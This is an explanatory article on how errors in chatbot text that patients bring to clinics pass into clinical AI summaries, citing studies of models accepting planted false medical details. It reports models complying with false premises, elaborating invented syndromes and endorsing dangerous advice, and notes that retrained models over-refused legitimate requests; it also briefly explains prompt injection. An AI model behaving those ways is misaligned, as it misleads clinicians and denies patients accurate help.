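# How errors pass from one AI model to another through the people who carry its output

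## How AI-written text travels from one system to another in human hands

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, called a token. These models power consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as a growing range of professional software that summarizes medical records, searches case law or reviews code. People move text between the two. A patient asks a chatbot to explain test results and takes the answer to a doctor, whose software then processes it. Lawyers forward chatbot-written research outlines, and developers submit code with model-drafted descriptions. The professional's software then receives any mistake in that text as ordinary input from a person who appears to vouch for it.

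### Courier, upstream model and receiving system

In medicine, AI products are already in use at both ends of this chain, for the patient and for the clinician. OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026) describes ChatGPT Health, which takes in a person's medical records, organizes information from different doctors and helps the person prepare for the next appointment. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a connection to Epic, a large electronic health record system. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarizes the record and points to the entries it drew on.

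Suppose a patient uses a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's visit. She mentions that amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, once upset her stomach. The chatbot writes a page about her history that includes the line "Allergy: penicillin". She prints the page, the front desk scans it into her chart, and the clinic's AI condenses the chart into a few lines for the doctor, including one that lists the allergy.

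The patient in this invented case is the *courier*, the person who takes text from one AI system and gives it to another, directly or through a document or conversation. The chatbot is the *upstream model*, the model that wrote the text. The clinic's software is the *receiving system*, the professional AI system that reads it. A courier may not know that there is a receiving system, as with this patient, who thinks she is giving a page to her doctor.

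Many people could end up in her position. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, with 22% using them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. What chatbots tell patients mostly reaches the chart informally, through a printout, a message or a remark during the visit. Stingl and Kaplan (2026) write in *How generative AI in health care is changing patient expectations* that most health systems have no structured route for patients to share a chatbot's explanations, and they describe a growing "shadow record" of such conversations that clinics don't see.

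### One stream of text

A doctor reading a chart can see that a patient's printout is different from a laboratory report. A language model has far fewer cues, because its instructions, the records and any pasted text reach it as one sequence. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no "data" or "instructions", only the "next token". Developers can mark the parts and train models to respect the marks, but he describes this as adding a distinction to a technology that does not inherently have one. The same weakness makes prompt injection possible, where text placed in a document acts on the model as an instruction, and it can also let an honest mistake through without any attacker.

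In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) measured how often models fail to recognize where pasted text ends. Each of their 300 editing tasks contained a request, a pasted text and, on the next line, a casual remark by the user that asked for nothing. All 20 models worked the remark into the edited text in some cases. OLMo-2-32B did so most often, in 66.7% of tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B least often, in 7.7%. The rate was 19% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After a user remarked "I barely slept last night", one model added a sleepless night to the technical question it was editing. When the remark resembled the pasted material, such as a code comment after code, the rate rose to 56% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

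A blank line before the remark did not help. Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate to 2% for Opus and 11.7% for GPT, and adding an instruction to leave out everything beyond the markers cut both to zero. These were editing jobs with harmless remarks, so the figures are evidence that models lose track of boundaries, but they don't measure how often medical errors pass through. The boundary was also known in these cases. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now marks longer pastes in one of its chat boxes, but Panthi and colleagues point out that when someone composes a message elsewhere and pastes it whole, the boundary falls inside a single paste and stays unmarked. The patient's printout has this problem because her own account and the chatbot's additions are in one block, and a marker around the block would not separate them.

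### Errors that are faithful to their source

The penicillin line is a *hallucination*, a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. This definition covers both cases because researchers use the word in more than one way. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for "plausible but false statements", while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes information that is not fully grounded or verifiable. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), definitions differ in what they compare the output with and in which source takes priority when two conflict.

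This dispute over terms has practical consequences in a chain of two models. The chatbot's line was false, and nothing the patient typed supported it. The clinic's AI then summarized a chart that contained the line, so its summary is correct when measured against its source. A test that compares summaries only with the chart would pass it, and a link from the summary to the supporting entry would take the doctor to the scanned page of the chatbot's text.

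Chatbots produce such lines partly because of how they are trained. OpenAI explains that models learn from fluent text that isn't labeled true or false, and that arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be predicted from patterns. Most tests then give credit for right answers and none for declining to answer, so guessing raises a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while its gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two models had similar shares of right answers, at 24% and 22%. These questions are hard and were chosen to expose guessing, so the error rate may be far lower when a model summarizes records it has been given. People who pass the text on have trouble spotting guesses because they are worded as confidently as facts.

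### What a person does to the text

People who carry AI output from one system to another rarely pass on all of it. They pick what seems relevant, shorten it, and may put it in their own words. They also vouch for it by passing it on. A doctor who asks about allergies and hears "penicillin" has no reason to suspect that the answer came from a chatbot. People often don't mention the AI. *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*, from the booking company Zocdoc, reports that one in five patients had hidden their AI use. In a survey by Phreesia, which sells software to clinics, 48% of AI users did not discuss with their doctor what the AI had told them.

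Some people who pass on AI output cannot say where it came from because they don't remember. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people think of short ideas for solving problems and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants had to say where the ideas and sentences had come from. When no AI had been involved, they named the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. They mostly mistook the chatbot's idea for their own, yet their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100. When the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the wording, they were right 79.3% of the time.

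These were keywords on topics such as ocean plastic, and people may remember a claim about their own health better. But if the same pattern holds for health claims, a patient who pastes a chatbot's page unchanged is more likely to remember where it came from than one who rewrites it. A rule that asks people who pass text on to declare AI use would then work worst for text they have rewritten.

The main advantage of having a person in the chain is that they can also remove errors. A patient who knows that she had an upset stomach and no rash may strike the line that says otherwise. Many patients carry the text because they doubt it. EMARKETER's *Patients’ trust AI for symptom checks more than for condition management* reports that 66% of the Phreesia respondents who take chatbot information to their doctor do so to verify it. But the doctor has to know that the patient wants it checked. If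 the page goes into the chart and the summary repeats only its contents, the patient's question becomes a statement.

It is harder to see how carefully people check AI output before passing it on. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In the 12.3% that produced a document, code or some other finished piece, users gave more detailed directions than in the other conversations, but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or notice missing context (by 5.2 points). This matters because people typically pass on finished documents, though the differences are small and, as Anthropic notes, users may have checked the work elsewhere.

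When software agents send text straight to one another, no person selects, vouches for or corrects it on the way, as someone carrying text between systems can. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models errors in these automated chains agent by agent. Training new models on AI-written text is also a separate process, because it changes the models themselves, while text carried by a person changes only what the receiving system reads for one task.

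### An early case in web search

Even when people label AI-written text with its origin, the system that receives it may not use the label. In 2023 the information scientist Daniel Griffin published two chatbot answers about the computer scientist Claude Shannon on his blog as examples of error, with a disclaimer saying they were untrue. Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard then drew on his post and presented the falsehoods as fact, according to Sims in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*. They credited Shannon with a paper he never wrote and gave no sign that the claim came from a language model. Microsoft corrected Bing and suggested that such errors are more likely on subjects that people have written little about online.

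Something similar had happened that February. NewsGuard had got ChatGPT to write a vaccine conspiracy story and published it, clearly labelled, to show what the chatbot would produce. TechCrunch's *AI is eating itself* (2023) describes how Bing repeated the text and cited it as a source. TechCrunch's reporters had sought that result with a pointed prompt, so Griffin's accident is better evidence of what can happen in ordinary use. Griffin was about as careful as someone passing on AI text can be, and his warning was on the same page as the error. Both cases involve first-generation search chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how often today's systems would fail in this way.

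### Counting the errors that survive

A short formula describes one pass through the chain:

**surviving errors = claims × error rate × (1 − share the courier removes) × carry-through rate × (1 − share the professional catches) + errors the receiving system adds**

The *carry-through rate* is the share of input errors that reappear in the receiving system's output. The last term covers new errors that the professional also misses.

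In a purely illustrative case, the chatbot's summary makes 40 claims and 5% of them are wrong, which is 2 errors. The patient removes 10% of the errors, leaving 1.8. The clinic's AI carries half of those into its own summary, leaving 0.9, and the doctor catches a third. That leaves an average of 0.6 errors per visit, counting a wrong appointment date the same as a wrong allergy and excluding any errors the clinic's AI adds. If the errors were independent, about 45% of such visits would end with at least one of these errors undetected.

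Each kind of safeguard acts on a particular factor. The table shows how much each factor would have to change, on its own, to halve the result to 0.3.

| Factor | Change needed | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 to 20 | Shorter summaries |
| Error rate | 5% to 2.5% | Upstream models that admit uncertainty |
| Share the courier removes | 10% to 55% | Prompts to compare the text with one's own records |
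| Carry-through rate | 50% to 25% | Markers around carried text; checks against independent records |
| Share the professional catches | One third to two thirds | Origin labels; asking the patient directly |

In the courier's row, people remove so few errors that even doubling the share they remove, from 10% to 20%, lowers the figure only from 0.6 to 0.53. A low carry-through rate is not always good. A clinic's AI that ignored everything patients bring would carry through no errors, but it would also lose the true report of a drug that another hospital prescribed. OpenAI Academy says that in tests with records from several institutions, ChatGPT has found real contraindications (reasons to avoid a treatment) that clinicians without the full history could miss.

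Errors that the receiving model adds need to be measured separately. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) makes the general point that an overall success rate can hide opposite changes, since a model call may correct some wrong answers while spoiling some right ones. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluation of the receiving model, physicians rated 99.1% of ChatGPT's responses safe when it worked with connected health records, across 4,363 ratings. The announcement gives no separate figure for records that already contained a chatbot's mistake. If the clinic then files the AI's summary in the chart, other models will read any errors that remain in it.

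The formula is accurate only if each share describes the errors that actually reach that stage. Most experiments measure one stage alone, often with errors that the researchers planted. Errors that get past the patient and the clinic's AI are likely to be the plausible ones, especially if two models tend to make mistakes on the same items. A doctor who catches a third of planted errors might catch only a tenth of these, which would raise the 0.6 in the example to 0.81.

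## A patient brings a chatbot's summary to the clinic

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, people were already asking the ordinary chatbot medical questions. *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* (Weinstock, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of 40 million users a day who ask about health, and its estimate that health makes up more than 5% of all prompts. Weinstock, a magazine columnist, opened her blood test results on a weekend and found that her vitamin B12 and ferritin (a protein that stores iron) were above the normal range. She asked ChatGPT about them because her doctor was offline. According to *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026), an article from the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York, patients also use AI to research symptoms and treatments, and the answers shape how they prepare for appointments.

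Some chatbots get those answers wrong much more often than others. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* examined 24 answers about acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, from each of five models. Of the 120 answers, 16 contained a clinical hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced nine of these, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview five, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 one each, and GPT-5.4 Thinking none. Clinicians judged that seven answers posed a safety risk, which they rated as low in every case. With only 24 answers per model, a model that made no errors in this sample could still have a true error rate of about one in ten. The answers also gave general information about one disease. Writing up one person's history, as the chatbot did for the penicillin patient, is a different task and may produce different kinds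 of errors.

Some wrong answers never reach a clinic because they persuade the patient to stay at home. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The cases it misjudged included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product since its launch. The study was a stress test of an early version, so the 52% is not an estimate for everyday use. When a patient wrongly decides to wait, neither the clinic's software nor the doctor has a chance to correct the mistake. Any study that starts when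 the text arrives at the clinic will miss these cases.

### Uploads, messages and speech

Patients who do come can bring a chatbot's text as a page, a message or something they say aloud. A page keeps the most clues to its origin. If the patient uploads it or hands it over unchanged, it still has the original headings and phrasing, and perhaps the product's name. A staff member who opens it may recognize it at once as a chatbot's. But the clinic's AI may get only the words, with a label that records who supplied the document but not who wrote it.

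A portal message, sent through a clinic's website or app for patients, has fewer clues about which words came from the chatbot. If a patient pastes in a paragraph from the chatbot and adds two sentences about her weekend, the whole message appears under her name, and it may not show where her own sentences begin. Software that sorts such messages or drafts replies to them then treats the whole text as her own description of her health.

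When a patient repeats a chatbot's claim aloud, every clue to its source can disappear. Many clinics now use an *ambient scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Suppose the penicillin patient leaves her printout at home. The doctor asks about allergies, she remembers the line on the page, and she answers "penicillin". The scribe drafts the sentence "Patient reports a penicillin allergy", which correctly records what she said. Scribes also make their own errors, but this one happened before the recording began, so comparing the note with the audio won't reveal it.

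Descriptions of symptoms can change in the same way. Imagine a man who occasionally notices a faint shimmer in one eye. He asks a chatbot about it and reads that "flashes and floaters" are warning signs of a torn retina. At the eye clinic he says he has been having flashes and floaters. He says this in good faith, because the phrase seems to him a better name for what he saw. But the ophthalmologist hears two warning signs from a patient who had, at most, one, and the scribe records both as symptoms. An examination would probably show whether his retina is torn, but both symptoms would remain in his history for the next system to summarize.

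Some patients name their source. *‘That’s what ChatGPT told me’* (Jeffries, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic and Cedars-Sinai are adapting to patients whose questions and suspected diagnoses come from AI. When a patient mentions ChatGPT, the doctor has a reason to ask what the patient noticed before consulting it. The scribe can pick up the remark too, but its finished note may not keep it. For example, the scribe might shorten "ChatGPT told me it's probably my gallbladder" to "Patient concerned about gallbladder disease", an ordinary clinical sentence that omits the chatbot.

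Doctors know that patients do this, but there is little evidence on how often they notice it in a particular visit. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* surveyed 1,692 physicians between January 15 and February 2, 2026. They generally assumed that their patients ask AI about health, and most found this acceptable within limits. Nearly half said they would never want patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Their general assumption doesn't show how often patients bring in AI output or mention it, and a count of the cases doctors notice would be too low anyway, because many patients in the Zocdoc and Phreesia surveys didn't disclose their AI use. More than 80% of the physicians used AI in their own work, mostly for documentation and summaries, so text that a patient brings has a good chance of being processed by a second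 model.

### Clinical wording and added details

The second model may handle a chatbot's prose better than the patient's own. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) took 1,000 questions from a US medical licensing exam, each describing a patient, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell them in three voices: a clinical one, a patient who described the illness through money troubles and work, and a patient who described it through family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Clinical language models were less accurate on the two patient versions. It is hard to tell why, because those versions were more than twice as long and contained extra details. Still, the result gives patients a legitimate reason to let a chatbot tidy up their account before a visit.

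The same experiment suggests that a chatbot may add details when it tidies a patient's account. A separate AI auditor checked that every fact in the original case appeared in the retelling, and Gemini had to try again if one was missing. Most of the patients' versions still contained something new and clinically relevant, such as a home remedy, a drug the patient had taken on their own initiative or an exposure. An auditor that checks only for missing facts will not catch invented ones. The researchers had asked for a story in character, at a setting that encourages variety, which probably made additions more likely. Patients usually want the reverse, a clinical page made from a personal story. But a patient who checks only that the chatbot has included everything she typed would also miss additions. To catch them, she also has to check that each line of the summary matches something she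 said.

### Tests with invented medical details

Omar, Sorin and colleagues at Mount Sinai measured how models respond to a false detail in a patient's case (*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, *Communications Medicine*, August 2025). They wrote 300 case descriptions, each containing one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition, and physicians validated them. The researchers prepared short and long versions with the same medical content and gave them to six models under three conditions, collecting 5,400 outputs.

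In the first condition, the models ran with standard settings. In the second, the researchers added a caution to the prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as one line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. In the third, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to zero. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or left the detail out.

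With standard settings, the models failed on an average of 66% of cases. GPT-4o did best, and a model that Medical Economics calls Distilled-DeepSeek did worst, failing more than 80% of the time. Short cases produced slightly more failures than long ones. In a follow-up paper, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran the fabricated-detail test on GPT-5.

| Model | Failures with standard settings | Failures with the caution |
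|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

Lowering the temperature brought no significant improvement. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. If the most likely continuation already describes an invented syndrome as real, reducing randomness only makes the model repeat that mistake more consistently.

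Besides repeating the false detail, models explained conditions that don't exist and described treatments for them. This increases the last term in the formula for surviving errors, which counts the errors that the receiving system adds. A doctor who reads a paragraph about an invented syndrome, with its causes and next steps, has to deal with several false statements instead of one.

Without the caution, GPT-5 accepted fabrications more often than GPT-4o did, but with it, far less often. The caution was one general sentence warning that something might be wrong, without identifying what. Since that was enough to bring failures below 8%, GPT-5 could probably already recognize most of the fabrications but didn't question them unless prompted. The caution may also have made it more hesitant about everything, which would lower its failure rate too. These rates are for models from 2025 and earlier,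 and newer ones may behave differently with or without the caution.

Models tested in May and June 2026 still accepted invented details. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B 100 questions about orthodontics, without cautioning them. Forty-five of the questions included something that doesn't exist, such as a made-up system of dental brackets listed among real ones. In 98 of the 225 answers to these questions (44%), the model described a nonexistent appliance or device at some length without expressing doubt. The share of accepted fabrications is probably higher, because some of the 45 questions involved invented people or journals, which Allaf and Ozcan counted in other categories.

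Allaf and Ozcan also counted every unsupported element as a hallucination, and by that measure found hallucinations in 89.8% of all 500 answers, including answers to questions with nothing planted in them. Most of these were citations that an automated search could not confirm. Only 13% of the answers contained an error that could change a treatment decision, by a classification the researchers devised themselves. Across models, the rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad measure, but only from 10% to 16% on the clinical one. The clinical measure is more useful for a patient's page, because a wrong reference matters much less than a wrong allergy.

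### Why a model goes along with a false premise

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on errors they had the knowledge to catch. Earlier work had shown that the models could match drugs' brand names to their generic names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that treated a drug's two names as different drugs, like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests and produced false medical information each time. Llama3-8B complied with 47. Llama3-70B rejected the most requests, but only 21.

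Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for being helpful, which inclines them to accept what a user takes for granted. Telling the models that they were allowed to refuse raised rejections to 31 of 50 for GPT-4o and 32 for GPT-4, but did little for the Llama models. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of 50 and gave the right reason. The researchers note that this reminder is hard to use in practice, because whoever writes it must know in advance which kind of fact the error will concern. A clinic can't know that for every page that patients bring.

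They also trained two of the models on 300 examples of flawed requests with clear refusals. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 flawed requests about cancer drugs, which had not been among the examples, compared with 12 before the training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the retrained Llama3-8B complied with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this acceptable because the models explained their refusals. Such refusals could matter more in a clinic, where a system that rejects a quarter of what patients correctly report would create a different safety problem.

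### How far a caution could help in a clinic

The one-line caution is attractive because a clinic or its software supplier can easily add it to the receiving system's instructions, with no effort from the patient or the doctor. In the first section's example, the clinic's AI passed on half of the errors it received, and 0.6 errors per visit reached the doctor and went unnoticed. That figure would be 0.78 if the AI passed on errors at GPT-5's standard rate of 65%, and 0.09 at GPT-5's rate with the caution.

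That calculation is too optimistic for most patients' pages. In all of these tests, researchers planted the false details or premises. The tests therefore cover only the step from the text the receiving system reads to the answer it gives, not how a chatbot produces such errors in ordinary conversation or how a patient reads them and decides to pass them on.

The kind of error matters even more. A model with good medical knowledge can notice that a syndrome doesn't exist, but it can't use that knowledge to notice that a particular woman isn't allergic to penicillin, because plenty of people are. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), a benchmark of planted false claims in health, finance and law, divides its questions into basic and advanced ones to test how much a model's defenses depend on its knowledge. That division doesn't cover the penicillin error, since no amount of general knowledge would expose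 it. To catch it, the model would need the woman's earlier records, or the doctor would need to ask what happened when she took the drug.

A caution can still make the model write "patient-supplied, unconfirmed" beside the line, but the model would have just as much reason to write this beside her true statements. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, her page contains an average of 38 true claims and 1.8 false ones after she has read it, and that the cautioned model questions 92% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. The doctor then gets about 1.7 justified warnings and 1.9 unjustified ones per visit. The 5% is an assumption, because Omar and colleagues' failure rates cover only fabricated details, not how often a caution makes a model doubt something true.

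The scoring also let a model pass if it left the false detail out of its answer. That is a good result for a question about an invented syndrome, but leaving an allergy out of a patient's history without comment is dangerous if the allergy is real, and the doctor can't tell that anything is missing. A model writing clinical summaries would therefore need a caution to keep doubtful claims and mark them as doubtful. The Mount Sinai team plans to repeat its test on real patient records with identifying details removed, which would bring the method closer to what a clinic's software does.

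### What the patient never typed

A summary can also mislead the doctor when every line is correct, because the chatbot has only the information it was given. Suppose a patient with a vitamin B12 result like Weinstock's takes a B12 supplement every morning and doesn't think to mention it. The chatbot may explain, accurately, that high B12 sometimes accompanies liver disease or blood disorders. Its summary for the doctor gives the right number and a reasonable list of causes, but it leaves out the most likely one, the supplement, and the clinic's AI can't recover that from the summary.

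This kind of error is an *omission*, the absence of a fact that matters. Researchers have to count omissions separately from hallucinations because a text can have either one without the other. The summary a doctor reads can lack important facts because the patient didn't type them or because the chatbot left them out.

The penicillin line contains both errors. The chatbot added an allergy that the patient didn't have and left out her upset stomach. If the page had included "Allergy: penicillin (upset stomach after amoxicillin)", a doctor would probably have recognized a side effect rather than an allergy.

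Reviewers look for hallucinations by checking whether the source supports each statement in the summary, and for omissions by checking whether the summary leaves out anything important in the source. Neither check would find the supplement, because neither text mentions it. The one-line caution doesn't help either, because there is no false statement for the model to flag. Someone has to ask the patient an open question or look at a record that doesn't depend on her memory, such as a list of prescriptions. Supplements bought without a prescription may not be on any list.

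In *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, Benton (2026) reports that Jordan Dale, who is responsible for medical information and AI at Houston Methodist Hospital, warns that chatbots answer poorly when patients leave out context. He welcomes their use on the condition that patients show him the chat. The full conversation is more useful than the summary because it separates what the patient typed from what the chatbot wrote. A doctor reading it could see that the woman had mentioned an upset stomach, that the word "allergy" came from the model, and that nobody had brought up supplements.

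Many appointments are too short for the doctor to read a long chat, and patients may not want to show all of it. Dale also points out that some of these tools fall outside HIPAA, the US law that protects medical information, and advises patients to think about what they share with them. This is sensible advice, but it makes omissions more likely. If a patient doesn't tell the chatbot about her psychiatric medication, for privacy, its summary will leave that medication out. If she then gives the clinic that summary as her medication list, the doctor may prescribe something that interacts with the missing drug.

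### Benefits for patients who prepare

Arriving prepared may still help patients. In *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026), patients who received AI-written summaries in non-clinical language before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better interactions with the doctor than other patients did. A likely reason is that people who already understand the basic terms can spend the appointment on their own questions.

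In that study, though, patients received the text and did not have to supply it. A good result there is evidence that preparation helps people talk to their doctors, but it is much weaker evidence about summaries that patients produce with a chatbot and bring along, because an error in those can enter the record. Patients also reported the benefit themselves. They are good judges of whether a conversation went well, but they can't easily tell whether it led to a better diagnosis.

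The physicians in the AMA survey made a similar distinction. They saw value in patients using AI for general questions about health and medications, but many preferred that patients not use it for tasks that need clinical judgment. Patients could apply the same distinction to the page they bring by writing questions instead of conclusions. "Could my supplement explain the high B12?" calls for an answer from the doctor, which will probably correct any mistake the chatbot made. "Elevated B12, possible liver disease" looks like a finding, and a clinic's AI can copy it into the chart without anyone having checked it.

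## False medical claims that gain credit from their format

A line such as "Elevated B12, possible liver disease" is easy to believe, even if a chatbot wrote it, because doctors write findings that way. *Authority laundering* occurs when a claim gains credibility from a format, venue or signature that did not involve checking it. This can happen without anyone meaning to deceive, for example when a patient has a chatbot tidy up her notes.

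### Wording, layout, venue and signature

The penicillin line from the first section can gain credit in four ways, even though no one asked the woman what happened when she took the drug. The chatbot turned an upset stomach into "Allergy: penicillin", and the clinical wording suggests that someone with training chose the term. The page has headings like those in a medical record, which suggest that someone took a history. When the front desk scans the page, the line enters the patient's chart, where most entries come from staff. If the doctor then signs a visit note that repeats the line, it also has a professional's signature.

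A patient can change the wording, but only the clinic decides what goes into the chart. Only the doctor knows whether her signature means she checked each line or takes responsibility for the whole note.

Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, proposes a related concept, "clinical language shielding", for false health claims presented with fluent medical terms, clinical-sounding reasoning and distorted or fabricated citations. The professional language makes the claims seem credible and keeps people from evaluating the content. The concept is theoretical and still needs testing, and it covers wording and citations but not charts or signatures. Malkoç's main remedy is to verify the identity of the source. That could expose a fake clinic's website, but it wouldn't help with the penicillin line, because the clinic knows who handed over the page.

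Trusting a professional format is usually reasonable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1% of the statements in a clinic's notes are wrong, compared with 5% on a chatbot's page. A doctor who mistakes the chatbot's page for a clinic's note will underestimate the risk of error fivefold, even if she knows exactly how reliable clinic notes are.

### A benchmark with notes, forum posts and vignettes

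In February 2026 Omar, Sorin and colleagues, the Mount Sinai team behind the fabricated-detail test, published a much larger benchmark in *The Lancet Digital Health*. HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the benchmark's three collections of text. For the first, two physicians added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. For the second, physicians picked 140 posts containing health myths from more than 760 posts on two public forums. The third consisted of invented patient cases, each with a false claim. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the number of these cases as 300.

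The researchers gave these texts to 20 models in more than 3.4 million prompts, though Mount Sinai's announcement mentions only nine models and over a million prompts. The total is so large because they presented the same content in 158,000 neutral prompts and again in ten rhetorical framings, each based on a logical fallacy. Henry Miller explains in Science-Based Medicine that they asked about false content and faulty reasoning separately.

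The table combines figures from HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* with Miller's rates for authority and slippery-slope framings.

| Text and framing | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Discharge notes, neutral | 46.1% |
| Forum posts, neutral | 8.9% |
| All texts, neutral | 31.7% |
| All texts, "many people support this" | 11.9% |
| All texts, warning of serious consequences if ignored | 34% |
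| All texts, endorsed by a senior clinician | 35% |

Acceptance was also low for the vignettes, so the overall rate of 31.7% depends on what share of the prompts used discharge notes.

The models accepted nearly half of the false recommendations in discharge notes, even though the neutral prompt asked them to review each recommendation and report anything medically incorrect. A clinic's AI that shortens notes usually has no such instruction, so it might question even fewer. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that it accepted 10.6% of the false claims in the benchmark, compared with 53% in the team's earlier vignette test, which didn't ask it to look for errors. But the two tests used different cases, so the prompt may explain only part of the difference.

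How often a model accepts false claims is also different from how often it passes them on. The benchmark required a yes-or-no verdict on each claim, but a model writing a summary can leave out a false claim without judging it, or repeat one it would have rejected if asked. As in the team's earlier test, the results cover only how the receiving system reads a text, and physicians or forum users supplied the errors.

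### Which models accepted the most

Smaller models generally accepted more of the false claims. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, accepted more than 45% on average, while models with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The small Gemma-3-4B-it accepted 63.6%. Size was only part of the explanation, since the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B had the lowest practical susceptibility of all.

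Models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones, according to a *Lancet* commentary that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*. This is surprising, since the extra training should help with medical claims. Training on many clinical notes may have taught these models to continue such notes fluently but not to check them for errors. Many specialized models are also small, which could explain the result too, so a fair test would compare each one with the general model it was built from.

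One medical model, MediPhi, appeared to accept no false claims, but Dennstädt explains that it refused to answer almost every question. To keep such a model from ranking first, Omar and colleagues also calculated the geometric mean of each model's scores for resisting false claims and recognizing fallacies. This is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, so a model needed to do well on both.

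Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret because every text in the benchmark contained a false claim, so a model that objected to everything would have had a perfect rate. The 8.9% rate for forum posts could mean that models are good at recognizing myths, or that they distrust whatever people write on forums. Such distrust would be a problem in a clinic, because patients describe real symptoms in much the same language as forum posts.

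### Cold milk for a bleeding esophagus

In one discharge note, the patient had bleeding caused by esophagitis, an inflammation of the esophagus. The inserted advice was to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted it. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, told HCPLive that a patient who drinks milk instead of going to the emergency room could die of the bleeding.

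The sentence looks normal on its own because milk is a familiar home remedy for heartburn and discharge notes are full of short instructions about food and drink. The advice is dangerous only when combined with the diagnosis. To notice this, a reader has to ask what the symptoms are and what they could mean if they return, which takes more effort than recognizing that a syndrome doesn't exist.

Suppose the hospital's AI turns this note into a plain-language page for the patient. The page carries the hospital's name and tells her to drink cold milk if her symptoms come back, next to correct instructions about her medication. When she notices blood a week later, she has written advice that appears to come from her doctors. A model or a person could still catch this error with general medical knowledge, unlike the penicillin allergy, which only the woman's history can disprove.

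Models also accepted advice in discharge notes to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. Both would probably do much less harm than the advice about milk. The benchmark counts all false recommendations equally, so 46.1% is the rate at which models accepted them, regardless of how harmful they were.

### Whether the format caused the gap

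Many reports attributed the difference between 46.1% and 8.9% to style. Miller writes that acceptance fell to 9% when the researchers phrased "the same false claims" like forum posts, and Dennstädt describes the claims as the same or similar. Eyal Klang, another senior researcher, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the wording of a claim matters more than its accuracy for these models. Reuters used the same interpretation in its headline, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

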